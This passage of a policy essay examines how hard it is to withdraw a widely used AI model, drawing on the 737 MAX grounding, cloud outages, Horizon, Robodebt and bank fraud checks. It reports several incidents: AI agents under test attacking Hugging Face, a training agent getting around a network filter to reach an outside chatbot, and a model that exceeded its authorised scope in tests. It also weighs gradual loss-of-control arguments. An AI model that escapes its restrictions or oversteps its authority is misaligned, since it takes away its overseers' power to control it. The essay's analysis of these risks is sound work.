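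Even so, the grounding was long and expensive. It lasted 20 months in the United States, and Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with the MAX until January 2023. Southwest estimated that the grounding cut its operating income by $828 million in 2019 alone, partly because the airline had planned its schedule around dozens of new MAX jets that Boeing could not deliver.

The case shows that regulators can ground a product for a long time when it provides a small share of capacity. It is much weaker evidence of whether they could do the same with a product that everyone needs. Grounding every 737, old and new, would have been a closer test of that.

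Withdrawing a shared AI model is easier than grounding an airliner in some ways and harder in others. A provider can shut off a model from its own servers, whereas each airline has to land and park its planes. A replacement model can be running within days if somebody has already tested it, while a new airliner takes years to order and build. But a model's faults can be harder to notice than a plane crash, because a model that wrongly rejects one claim in fifty harms people who may never find out about each other. A replacement model may also share the original's faults, which is unlikely when an airline replaces a Boeing with an Airbus because the flight software is entirely different.

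### What sudden outages do

Unplanned outages give institutions no time to prepare. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that made Windows computers crash and restart repeatedly. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many machines by hand. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, fewer than 1% of all Windows machines. Delta Air Lines took longer to recover than its competitors because its crew-scheduling software could not catch up with the backlog of changes. It cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

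Amazon's cloud failure of October 2025 also outlasted its original cause. Two automated processes interfered with each other and erased the internet address of a database service in Virginia. Engineers restored the database in under three hours, but by then so many of Amazon's other systems were trying to reconnect that they overloaded the one that starts new servers. The disruption lasted about 14 and a half hours. It took down many services, including Snapchat, the British tax authority's website and the AI search company Perplexity.

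Both failures suggest that when many institutions stop at once, the outage lasts longer than the fault that caused it, because they all restart at the same time. A provider that brings back a suspended model would face the same rush, although it could restore access to customers in batches.

The largest outage of AI models in 2026 came on 3 September, when Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all failed on the same morning. Walker (2026) noted in *Widespread AI outage underway* that outages are common but it is unusual for all three to go down together. Claude's problems began at 6:23 a.m. Pacific Time and lasted almost three hours, according to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*. Some Grok services were down for about three and a half hours. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's problems began 80 minutes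 after Claude's and that OpenAI blamed a routing error.

SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, blamed an outage at its Memphis computing centre and apologised to its "impacted compute partners" without naming them. Anthropic is an obvious candidate, since it pays $1.25 billion a month for Colossus 1, according to a Bloomberg figure cited by Constantin (2026) in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*. But Anthropic mentioned only an infrastructure issue, and nobody has confirmed that the three outages shared a cause. If the Memphis failure did take down both Claude and Grok, an office that kept one as the fallback for the other was relying on a single building for part of its work, despite having two contracts. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues more generally that counting safeguards is less informative than finding out what they all depend on.

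Some users suggested that people who had lost access to Claude and Grok rushed to ChatGPT and overloaded it. The timing fits, but there is no proof. Slightly better evidence comes from June 2024, when Perplexity ran out of capacity during a ChatGPT outage and blamed a surge in requests, according to Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024).

Monitor's *Trenutek, ko so obstali ChatGPT, Claude, Grok in Gemini* (2026), a Slovenian report on the September outage, remarks that the world, surprisingly, did not stop. This is fair evidence that institutions can still manage a morning without AI, but poor evidence that they could manage a month. In the queue model, a three-hour stop sets the thinly staffed benefits office back only about 600 case-days, compared with 35.1 million for a 30-day stop.

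Short outages may even help, by giving customers a reason to keep a fallback. The network-testing company Ookla counted the days on which user complaints about an AI service exceeded ten times their normal level. Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026) reports that the total rose from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026, with Claude accounting for 39 of the 51 and ChatGPT for two. Claude's customers have thus had much more practice at working without it. An office that uses a very reliable model may, like AccComp's accountants, never find out which tasks it can no longer do without the model.

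### Could a dangerous model be too widely used to withdraw?

Some researchers fear that people could eventually lose control over AI because they depend on it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state even if no AI system seizes power. It doesn't state outright that a model could become too widely used to withdraw, but it contains most of the premises for that conclusion.

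The argument begins with pressure to adopt AI. A firm that insists on close human oversight loses business to one that doesn't, and governments want cheaper administration and fear falling behind other countries. Kulveit and colleagues expect those who resist to be displaced eventually. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this scenario includes only the feedback that makes matters worse, so society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition, whereas people have often fought over new technologies and changed their course. This is a little unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and coordinate. They answer that companies made rich by AI could use their money to shape policy and public opinion. The two sides mainly disagree about how strong the resistance would be, which nobody can measure yet.

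The next premise is that the alternatives to AI disappear. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and workers to stop investing in a skill as soon as they think AI will replace it, possibly before AI can do the job. The loss need not be permanent. AccComp's accountants relearned their work, but they had help from outside experts. If every institution loses the same skill, there may be few experts left to hire.

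*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that people with every legal right to stop a model will find that doing so is no longer feasible. It adds that institutions can avoid this if they keep experienced staff and independent fallbacks, and test the transition to those fallbacks.

When many offices share a model, withdrawing it can be harder to justify because there may not be enough substitutes for all of them. The number of offices does not by itself change the decision. If 100 thinly staffed offices share a faulty model, stopping it does 100 times as much harm as it would at one office, but the fault also does 100 times as much harm, so stopping is still justified only if the chance of a fault is at least 70%. A single office that can switch models within two days should stop if that chance is even 0.3%. If all the offices switch at once and each gets three-eighths of the capacity it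 needs, the threshold is about 10%. For an office that gets no capacity, it is 70%.

The threshold also falls as the fault gets worse. If the harm per office is $5 billion instead of $50 million, even an office with no substitute should stop using the model when the probability of a fault reaches 0.7%. So the argument is weakest for the catastrophic faults that worry its supporters most, provided that the people in charge believe the warning. They may well doubt a warning about a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet, given that the FAA waited for wreckage before acting.

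Supporters of the argument also expect providers and everyone who relies on the model to oppose its withdrawal politically. This is plausible, but a provider's rivals would gain customers if regulators suspended its model, and countries that use other models would lose little by acting first. Boeing had access to the president, yet the United States grounded the 737 MAX within days of its second crash, after most of the world had already done so.

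The last step, from a model that nobody can withdraw this year to a permanent loss of control, has the least support, although it needs the most. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a build-up of smaller disruptions that weakens society until some critical event sets off a catastrophe. In the pathway it maps, the disruption comes from people losing their jobs and incomes, not from a failed attempt to withdraw a model. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* sets a stricter standard of evidence, under which handing decisions to AI does not amount to permanent disempowerment and failing to recover for some period does not prove that recovery is impossible. A government that can't drop a model now might manage it a year later, after buying capacity elsewhere and training people. It would fail only if its dependence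 kept growing faster than its alternatives.

Wide use could therefore plausibly delay the withdrawal of a dangerous model by weeks or months, which could be very harmful. Whether it could prevent withdrawal permanently is still speculation. Customers might also make things worse by trying to protect themselves. Jedlička recalls the classic case of a rumour that ruins a sound bank because everyone withdraws their money at once. Similarly, if customers heard a rumour that regulators were about to order a model's withdrawal, they could rush to other providers and use up those providers' spare capacity before any order came.

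### Holding a model back before release

OpenAI stopped work on its newest models several times in 2026, but these pauses mostly affected models that customers did not yet have, so they are weak evidence that a company can withdraw a dangerous model. In July, OpenAI agents under test attacked the software company Hugging Face. OpenAI then imposed a two-week pause on some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI began supplying GPT-6 Astra to customers six days after that run restarted.

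On 20 September an agent in a training run got around a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI said it would pause all other training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Inference means running a finished model, so the pause, read literally, could include agents that customers use. The press took it to mean a pause in training, and the public accounts don't mention OpenAI withdrawing any model already on sale.

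About a week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI gave up revenue and perhaps some of its lead over competitors. But no benefits office had rewritten its prompts for GPT-6.1 Astra or let caseworkers go because of it, so nobody outside OpenAI needed a substitute, and unfavourable test results were enough to stop the release.

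If OpenAI had discovered the same fault a year after release, it would still have been technically able to switch the model off, but thousands of institutions would have needed a replacement, and many would have asked for stronger proof. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after their release, in June 2026, on the US government's instructions. In *Is Singapore ready for an AI outage?*, Lee treats that suspension as a warning and imagines a bank customer abroad whose AI assistant stops working halfway through checking a suspicious payment.

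A provider can also restrict a released model without withdrawing it. The public version of GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced requests about hacking, and OpenAI reserves the full capabilities for a small group of testers. These limits don't affect most customers' work, so imposing them on a widely used model is much easier than withdrawing it. But they help only when the danger comes from a capability most customers don't need. A model that exceeds its authority while doing ordinary work, as GPT-6.1 Astra did in tests, would be much harder to restrict.

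## Government services that must continue

A benefits office has to process every claim it receives, and its claimants have nowhere else to go. A company that can't keep up with demand can turn new customers away, as Moonshot AI did, and those customers can go to a competitor. When a benefits office falls behind, claimants have to wait, and many phone to ask what has happened, which takes up more staff time.

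The law limits how long government offices may keep applicants waiting. American states generally have 30 days to decide an application for food stamps, and seven days for the poorest households. Dutch public bodies that miss a deadline can owe the applicant a daily penalty, up to a total of €1,442 per decision. British law sets no fixed limit for many benefits, but in 2015 the High Court ruled that the Department for Work and Pensions had acted unlawfully by taking 13 months and 10 months to decide two people's disability claims.

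Stopping an AI system can therefore cause an agency to break the law. Suppose the imaginary benefits office normally decides a claim in 20 days and the law allows 30. In the queue model, a 30-day stop adds as many as 18 days to the wait at the thinly staffed office, so some decisions would miss the legal deadline. At the well-staffed office it adds at most six days, which keeps decisions within the limit. A court may not accept a staff shortage as an excuse. In 2023 a federal judge ordered New York City to clear its backlog of applications for food stamps and cash aid, although the city blamed a surge in applications and too few workers.

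Leaving a faulty model running can break the law too, because the office has a duty to pay people who qualify. But lateness is much easier to prove than a model's error, because every file is dated, while a claimant may never learn that the model misread her payslip. An office that mainly wants to avoid being sued therefore has a reason to leave the model on.

### A week without the benefits website

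Britain recently had a large test of whether benefits can continue when systems are shut down, although the systems were ordinary online services, not AI. LBC's *State pensions and child maintenance back online after cyber attack on DWP* reports that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) detected a cyber-attack on 26 November 2026 and took several services offline as a precaution, including the websites for Universal Credit and disability benefits. Universal Credit, which 8.4 million people were receiving in August, was back online by 2 December, and other services followed in stages.

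The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) said regular payments continued while its Universal Credit platform was down after a cyber attack. The department makes about 2.5 million payments a day, worth £1.3 billion, according to LondonLovesBusiness' *DWP restores Universal Credit platform after cyber attack*. The minister, Pat McFadden, explained that the department clears payments several days in advance.

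The Department for Work and Pensions also relaxed its own rules. In *Temporary disruption to some DWP online services*, it promised not to penalise people who missed appointments or couldn't report changes because of the attack. It said staff could backdate new claims where appropriate and handle urgent cases by phone. A public body that loses a system can often waive the deadlines it imposes on claimants, but usually not those the law imposes on it.

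Backdating a claim also doesn't help someone pay this week's bills. IBTimes UK's *DWP Promises Funds Will Be 'Paid as Normal' After Cyber Attack* describes a 19-year-old carer who borrowed from friends when an expected payment didn't arrive. The department said it had seen no sign that the attack delayed any regular payments, and nobody has established what happened to his payment.

The DWP's experience suggests that existing claimants are fairly easy to protect, since an office can often pay them what it paid last time. New claims are harder because each one needs a decision, and the imaginary office uses its model to make those decisions.

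### Horizon: still running after the courts found it faulty

Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software, is the best-known case of a faulty system that a public body can't get rid of. It too is ordinary software rather than AI. Fujitsu began installing it in British post offices in 1999. Bugs made it look as though money was missing from branch accounts, and courts wrongly convicted nearly 1,000 of the people who ran the branches, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office delays signing Horizon replacement for third time*. A further 10,000 can claim compensation because the Post Office made them cover losses that didn't exist. In 2019 the High Court ruled that Horizon contained "bugs, errors and defects" and that there was a material risk that these had caused the shortfalls.

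The Post Office still uses it. It has tried several times to move away from Horizon or from Fujitsu:

| When | Plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| From 2015 | Replace Fujitsu and Horizon with IBM and its technology | The Post Office went back to Fujitsu |
| Until 2022/23 | Move Horizon from Fujitsu's data centres in Belfast to the public cloud | The Post Office dropped the plan |
| Until 2024 | Build a replacement in-house | The budget rose from £180 million to £1.1 billion, and the Post Office dropped the project |
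| From 2026 | Accenture takes over running Horizon, and OneView Commerce supplies new till software | Both companies have signed contracts |

PublicTechnology's *Post Office to issue 2026 tenders for £120m Horizon deals* (2024) reports the end of the cloud plan. Computer Weekly's *Can the Post Office project to replace Horizon be rescued* reports that government reviewers rated the in-house replacement "currently unachievable". Paul Anastassi, the Post Office's interim technology chief, now expects to remove Horizon before 2030, according to Slashdot's *After 16 Years, 'Interim' CTO Finally Eradicating Fujitsu and Horizon*. OneView Commerce (2026) said in August that the partners were still working out the timetable.

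The Post Office keeps extending Fujitsu's contract for the Horizon system. In a 2021 notice, it said it expected some of Fujitsu's development work to end in March 2023. One extension covered the year to March 2026, and another, costing £41 million, runs to 31 March 2027. The Post Office's *1 Year Extension of the Horizon Services Agreement* (2025) warns that a further 6 to 12 months may be necessary. It describes Horizon as five systems in one, written in outdated programming languages and covering areas such as banking, government services and mail. It says that no product on the market could replace Horizon without significant development, and that "it would not be possible to simply hand this system over to another supplier".

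The failed replacements suggest that these difficulties are real, though the Post Office had a reason to stress them because it was explaining why it had not opened the work to competition. The law allowed the extension partly because it cost less than half of the contract's original value of £847 million. That test applies to each change separately, so a buyer can pass it repeatedly. The contract's total value is now £2.48 billion.

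Unwillingness to admit error seems to explain why the Post Office kept Horizon for most of the years before 2019, when it insisted in court that the system was reliable. Since then, it has kept Horizon mainly because it depends on the system. Lack of money also contributed, and a government spokesperson blamed "past under-investment", according to The London Economic's *Post Office pay £47m to extend Horizon IT contract for another year*.

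The Post Office reduced the harm from its Horizon software without replacing it. It stopped prosecuting branch managers over shortfalls in 2015, even though Horizon still produces them. In a 2024 YouGov survey for the public inquiry, about seven in ten branch managers said they had seen an unexplained discrepancy since 2020. An institution that can't stop using a faulty system may still be able to stop acting on its output.

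Public bodies can also depend on old software that has caused no scandal. British police still use a criminal-records database launched in 1974, and its replacement was originally due in 2020. The government is paying to run both systems side by side, according to Clubic's *Le Royaume-Uni paie 9,5 millions de livres pour maintenir un système*. It plans to switch off the old one in late 2027 or early 2028, after police forces confirm that they can manage without it. Running both is expensive, but it lets the police return to the old system if the new one fails.

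### Robodebt: easy to stop, but it ran for four years

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which looked for people who had received too much in benefits, also used ordinary software. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures were for the whole year. The software's central calculation divided each person's yearly income by 26 and treated the result as their income for every fortnight.

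Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half. The software would calculate her income as A$1,000 a fortnight all year, including while she was claiming. The government would write to ask her to explain the difference. If she couldn't find her old payslips, it would demand money she didn't owe.

In late 2014, government lawyers advised that averaging income in this way was inconsistent with the law. The scheme went ahead in 2015, and from 2017 a tribunal repeatedly ruled against debts based on averaging. The government didn't appeal, but it kept relying on averaging alone until November 2019, shortly before it conceded a test case in the Federal Court.

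The Australian government wrongly collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 people through Robodebt, its automated debt recovery scheme. It agreed to repay them, cancel the remaining debts and pay A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million. These payments total about A$1.34 billion. In the 2015 budget, the government had expected the package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

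Money and unwillingness to admit error explain the delay much better than dependence does. The budget had already counted the savings, and the royal commission that investigated the scheme found that officials had misled the ombudsman about it. Staff could have stopped the letters and gone back to checking fewer cases themselves without interrupting anyone's benefit payments.

These two motives also strengthened each other. Conceding that averaging was unlawful meant the government might have to repay every debt based on it, and each month of operation added more of these debts. A system can thus become more expensive to stop the longer it runs, even if no service depends on it, because stopping it draws attention to what it has already done.

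### SyRI: ended by a court

The Dutch government's SyRI system combined benefits, tax, housing and other records to identify people who might be committing fraud. It is unclear whether SyRI used AI. The state said it did not use a self-learning system but would not disclose the model, so the court could not check. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because outsiders could not see how the system worked. The government accepted the judgment and stopped using SyRI.

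The Dutch government could easily stop using SyRI after the judgment. Officials had used it in only a few cities, inspectors had other ways to find fraud, and no one needed it to receive a benefit. It wasn't saving much money either, and the newspaper *de Volkskrant* reported in 2019 that it had not yet uncovered a single case of fraud. The government kept it until the judgment mostly because it believed the system was lawful. That is a milder failing than the Australian government's, since the legal question was open until the court ruled and the Dutch government didn't contest the judgment.

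### Reopening past decisions

Switching off a faulty system doesn't undo the harm it has already done to people. Its wrong decisions stay in force until someone finds and corrects them, and public bodies can't simply accept these mistakes as a normal part of their work.

The Post Office Horizon scandal shows how long redress can take. By 30 September 2026 the government had paid about £1.73 billion to more than 14,000 people, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. That is roughly twice the original value of Fujitsu's Horizon contract. The government had settled 87% of the claims it had received but was preparing to reopen some of them. People who had accepted a fixed sum would be able to ask for an independent review if they thought their claim was worth more.

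The Dutch student finance agency, DUO, dealt with its mistakes much faster. It had used a simple risk profile, not machine learning, to choose which students to investigate for falsely claiming to live away from their parents. It stopped using the profile in 2023 after journalists found signs of discrimination. In November 2024 the government promised about €61 million to more than 10,000 students, without trying to work out which of them had broken the rules.

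A blanket refund like this pays some people who don't deserve it, but it avoids a review of each case. It works best when the state has taken money, because the state knows how much it took. If a model has wrongly rejected claims, the office has to work out what each person should have received, often from documents that are years old. People who gave up after a rejection may be hard to trace.

Suppose the imaginary benefits office rejects 1,000 claims a day and discovers that its model has been misreading evidence for two years. It has 730,000 rejections to check, which would take 100 caseworkers a full year if each reviewed 20 a day. But the office needs the same caseworkers to sort new claims while the model is off. If it has only enough staff for one of these jobs, it may have to postpone the other.

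The office also needs to know which decisions the model influenced. The US Department of Veterans Affairs gave its clinical staff AI chat tools but had no way to identify the records they wrote with them, its inspector general found in a review that ended in February 2026. If someone discovered a dangerous error in one of these tools, the department couldn't easily find the affected patients. The department accepted the inspector general's recommendations, according to FedScoop's *VA clinical staff rushed to use generative AI without oversight, watchdog finds*. A benefits office whose staff paste claims into an optional assistant could have the same problem, because it would struggle to find the assistant's past mistakes even after easily switching it off.

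### AI systems that public bodies have dropped

Several public bodies have given up AI systems without much trouble. *The Guardian* reported in January 2025 that the UK's Department for Work and Pensions had dropped at least six AI prototypes, including one meant to speed up disability payments. Amsterdam spent years building a model to select welfare applications for investigation, and tried hard to make it fair. When a pilot showed that the model was still biased, the city ended the project, and caseworkers continued to choose which applications to investigate.

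New York City's chatbot for business owners lasted longer. In March 2024 *The Markup*, a news site that investigates technology, found it was advising businesses to break the law, for example by telling employers they could take a share of their workers' tips. The city kept it online. In January 2026 a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said he planned to shut it down to save money. No service depended on the chatbot, so the delay looks more like Robodebt than Horizon, though with far less harm. Mamdani probably found the decision easier because the project was his predecessor's and he had no mistake of his own to admit.

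In each of these cases the AI was a trial or an addition, and the people or websites that had done the work before were still there. The cases show that public bodies can drop an AI system at this stage, but they are little evidence of what happens once a system has replaced its predecessor. None of the AI cases here involves a public body that kept a faulty model because it couldn't deliver a service without it, though a body in that position would have little reason to announce it. The clearest example of that problem, Horizon, is ordinary software.

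### Can a government act without its supplier?

Goodwin and Salem (2026) argue in *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government ‘for the People’?* that private AI is weakening the American government's ability to act for itself. They write that earlier outsourcing replaced civil servants with contractors' employees, whereas AI replaces both with a private company's system. Policy decisions then move into purchasing contracts, where the public has no say. They also note that Claude runs inside products from Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon that agencies already use, so a single company could disrupt some of the government's most critical work.

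Their main example is the attempt to remove Claude from federal agencies in 2026, which they think showed that the government would be badly placed to respond if Claude were dangerous. But they also take the six-month phase-out as a sign that officials didn't really believe Claude was dangerous. If so, the six months are poor evidence of how fast agencies could move in an emergency.

Goodwin and Salem also note that nobody can reliably identify code that Claude helped write. This would be a serious problem if an order banned everything Claude had produced, but it matters much less for keeping services running because the finished code works without Claude.

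One view is that career civil servants would serve as an early warning system, alerting Congress to problems. But Robodebt shows that keeping experienced officials doesn't guarantee anyone will listen to them. Government lawyers correctly warned about the scheme before it began, and it went ahead anyway. The government also had no outside AI supplier to blame.

In the long run, Goodwin and Salem want the civil service to design and develop its own AI tools, which would help if a supplier withdrew its product or changed its terms. But this would be slow and might fail. The Post Office spent years trying to leave a supplier through an in-house project that failed, and ended up extending the contract.

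The argument is most convincing as a claim about how quickly a government can replace a supplier. The Post Office is now replacing Fujitsu, but it couldn't have done so in the month after the 2019 judgment. A government that gave an AI company both its work and its knowledge of that work could also be unable to replace the company quickly.

Aqrawi-Whitcomb concludes in *Managing the AI Future* (2026) that governments should insist on safeguards before they buy AI, because once it is part of payroll or emergency services "that leverage is gone". This is slightly too strong, since the Post Office negotiated better governance terms in its latest contract extension with Fujitsu, but a buyer who can't leave still has little leverage.

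Her own example is the Kurdistan Region of Iraq, where a digital payroll serves more than 800,000 people. The region suffered 809 drone and missile attacks between February and April 2026. If it adds AI to its payroll, it will need a way to pay people when the connection fails. The same fallback would let it keep paying them if it had to switch the model off because of a fault.

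## Banks, payments and markets

A bank may have only seconds to decide whether to release a payment, whereas benefits claimants can often wait a few days while an office works without its model. Finance also has more experience than government of stopping automated systems suddenly, because regulators expect trading firms to be able to halt their automated orders at once.

### The kill switch in trading

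On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes because it could not stop its own software. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, a technician had installed new software on only seven of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to the exchanges. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Orders that reached the eighth server therefore started Power Peg, which kept trading because it could no longer detect when an order was complete. While handling 212 customer orders, Knight's system traded 397 million shares.

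Knight's staff had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect the system, so they searched for the fault while it was still trading. They suspected the new software and removed it from the seven servers where it was working properly. This rollback made matters worse, because those servers still held Power Peg and began running it, as the eighth already was. Knight was losing about $10 million a minute on average, so cutting off all eight servers before looking for the cause would have been far cheaper.

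The SEC adopted the main American rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010, before this incident, which people often describe as the origin of today's rules. It requires brokers with direct access to a market to have automatic controls that block orders that exceed preset limits or look like mistakes. Knight was the first firm the SEC penalised under the rule, and it paid $12 million.

In the European Union, firms that trade by algorithm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders, on any or all of the markets they use. This rule comes from technical standards under MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, which have applied since January 2018. A firm must also know which algorithm and which trader or client is behind each order. It must be able to shut an algorithm down without causing disorderly trading, have another way to manage the remaining orders and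 positions, and review these arrangements every year.

A kill switch can't undo completed trades. By the time Knight's system stopped, the firm had accidentally bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and sold short about $3.15 billion in 74 others. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks. Knight had to close its remaining positions at a loss, and survived because investors put in $400 million.

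Stopping can also cause trouble when many firms do it together. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Many automated trading firms paused as prices fell, which was prudent for each firm but left few buyers. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange then halted trading in one important futures contract for five seconds, and its price began to recover. AI agents could also withdraw from a market together. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, has examined what might happen when agents at different institutions respond to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

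### Why a fraud check is harder to halt

When one trading firm stops, its customers can usually trade through another. Knight told customers to send their orders elsewhere, and other brokers could take them. A fraud model is harder to halt because a bank runs its customers' transactions through it before releasing their money.

British bank transfers usually arrive within seconds, and the sending bank can't simply take the money back. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to let customers send instant payments, which must arrive within ten seconds. If a bank switches off the model that checks these payments, it has to choose almost immediately between holding them and letting them through unchecked.

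An imaginary bank handles a million payments a day, of which 200 are fraudulent. Its AI model flags 10,000 payments a day, including 160 of the frauds. The bank's 200 analysts check all of these, and at 60 payments each they could check up to 12,000 a day. The bank has also kept an older set of rules, which flags 30,000 payments a day, including 120 of the frauds. In this example, analysts recognise every fraud they check.

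| What the bank does | Payments still waiting after one day | Frauds that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the AI model on | 0 | 40 |
| Holds every payment until an analyst checks it | 988,000 | 0 |
| Releases every payment | 0 | 200 |
| Uses the old rules and holds what analysts can't check | 18,000 | 80 |
| Uses the old rules and releases what analysts can't check | 0 | 152 |

Analysts can check barely 1% of the payments, so people alone can't replace the model. The bank also needs other software to flag payments for review, and enough people to check them.

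If the AI model develops a fault and misses 120 frauds a day instead of 40, using it is still better than releasing every payment, or using the old rules and releasing whatever the analysts can't check. With 500 analysts, however, the bank could check all 30,000 payments that the old rules flag, and only 80 frauds would get through, so it should switch the faulty model off. As with the benefits office, whether stopping makes sense depends on the size of the fallback.

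The real choice is probably harder than it appears in the table, because criminals who learn that a bank has stopped checking payments will send it more fraudulent ones.

The law limits both options. A British bank must normally deliver a payment by the end of the next business day. Since October 2024 it has been able to hold one for up to four business days, but only if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud, and a broken model presumably isn't grounds to suspect every payment. If the bank lets payments through, it may have to compensate customers, because British banks must reimburse most victims tricked into sending money by bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks share the cost. A bank therefore bears much of the harm from running without a fraud check, whereas claimants bear most of the harm from a benefits office's mistakes.

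Sanctions rules are stricter still. The British authorities can fine a bank for paying someone on a sanctions list even if the bank had no reason to know, so it can't treat a few payments that its checks miss as an ordinary business cost. But sanctions checks are easier to run without AI, because they mainly compare names with a list, which ordinary software has done for decades. A bank that uses AI to dismiss false matches could go back to having people review more of the matches.

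Some other checks can wait, such as those for money laundering, which banks often do after payments have gone through by searching for patterns across many transactions. A bank could stop using its model for these checks over a weekend, then run the transactions through it or a substitute on Monday. This would leave a backlog much like the benefits office's, though reporting suspicious transactions late could still break the law.

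Card payments already have a fallback. When a bank can't respond to a request to approve a purchase, Visa or Mastercard can decide on its behalf using rules agreed in advance. In 2020, Visa announced a version that uses deep learning to imitate the bank's own decisions. This version should work well if one bank loses its model, but it would be little help if regulators ordered everyone to stop using AI for such decisions.

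Lawmakers can also remove a check from the payment itself. For instant payments in euros, the EU now requires banks to check their customers against its sanctions list at least once a day, rather than during each transfer. If the daily check fails in the morning, the bank has some hours to fix it before the next one is due.

A control can also stop working without anyone turning it off. In January 2023, the British bank Starling discovered that its automated sanctions screening had been checking customers against only a fraction of the full list since 2017. The FCA fined Starling £29 million in 2024 for this and other failings in its financial crime controls. Customers did not notice the problem because their payments went through as usual.

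### Rules on keeping services running

Since March 2025, British financial firms have had to show that they can keep each important service within its impact tolerance in severe but plausible scenarios. They must also identify the people, technology and suppliers that each service needs. This helps them prepare to stop using a model, because they have to work out how long customers could manage without the service.

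But the tolerances may discourage firms from switching off a faulty model. If a bank switches off a faulty fraud model and payments pile up, it may exceed its tolerance within hours. If it leaves the model on, payments keep moving and the bank stays within a tolerance that measures only delay, even if the model approves payments it should block. The bank could still break other rules, such as those on money laundering.

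Shelby proposes that tolerances should cover correctness as well as time. A bank would decide in advance how bad its model's answers could get before it treated the service as having failed. It could check for this by regularly giving the model cases with known answers and watching for changes in the payments it receives. Firms can already do this under British rules, which let them add other measures to the time limit that every tolerance must include.

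Regulators also recognise that carrying on can be worse than stopping. The Financial Policy Committee expects banks hit by a cyber-attack to complete critical payments by the end of the day they fall due, but accepts that in rare cases meeting the deadline could do more damage than missing it, for example if the bank's data might be corrupt. The same reasoning could apply to a bank that suspects its model is causing thousands of wrong decisions.

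The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to plan for leaving a technology supplier as well as for outages. Under Article 28, a firm needs an exit strategy for every outside technology service that supports a critical or important function. The firm must be able to leave without disrupting its business, breaking other rules or harming service to clients. It has to identify alternatives, plan how to move its work and data to them, and test the plan sufficiently.

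Another article requires the contract to include a transition period, during which the old supplier keeps providing the service. This helps a bank that is leaving because of price or poor support, but not one that has found a dangerous fault in the model and wants to stop using it immediately. That bank depends on the contingency measures that DORA also requires, so an exit plan and a fallback need separate tests.

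In its rules on outsourcing, the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, expects firms to plan for both an orderly departure from a supplier and a "stressed exit", such as one after the supplier fails.

### Does anyone oversee the AI companies directly?

The Treasury has designated four companies as critical third parties but, according to Wraight, had not added a specialist AI developer by 25 November 2026. National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System* (2026) explains that the regulators can demand information from the four, assess their resilience and make rules for them, but only for the services that matter to the whole financial sector. The regime may cover some AI, because Google makes frontier models and the other three sell access to models through their clouds. How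 much it covers will depend on whether the regulators count those models among the services that matter.

More designations could follow, because the law sets no limit on their number. The House of Commons Treasury Committee has said the government may need to consider designating specific AI firms as finance uses more AI, according to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026).

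The EU's list is longer but has a similar gap. In November 2025, the EU's three financial supervisory authorities designated their first critical technology providers under DORA. They started from the registers in which financial firms record their technology contracts, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). The list had 19 companies, and still had 19 in July 2026. They include the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as well as Bloomberg, IBM and the telecoms company Orange, according to National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector*. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was on the list. The authorities collected the registers in spring 2025, so the list reflects how much firms relied on AI companies then.

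Designating OpenAI or Anthropic would probably help regulators learn about faults sooner and press for better warnings before a model changes. But under both regimes, banks would still be responsible for having their own fallback, and they may have less reason to keep one if the provider becomes more reliable.

### What regulators have found about concentration

In its *Financial Stability Report* of 26 November 2026, the Bank of England warned that advances in frontier AI were making cyber and operational risks a more prominent threat to financial stability. It said these advances were also tying institutions more closely together through shared technologies and providers. It cited recent incidents as evidence that AI agents are difficult to control, both individually and in groups.

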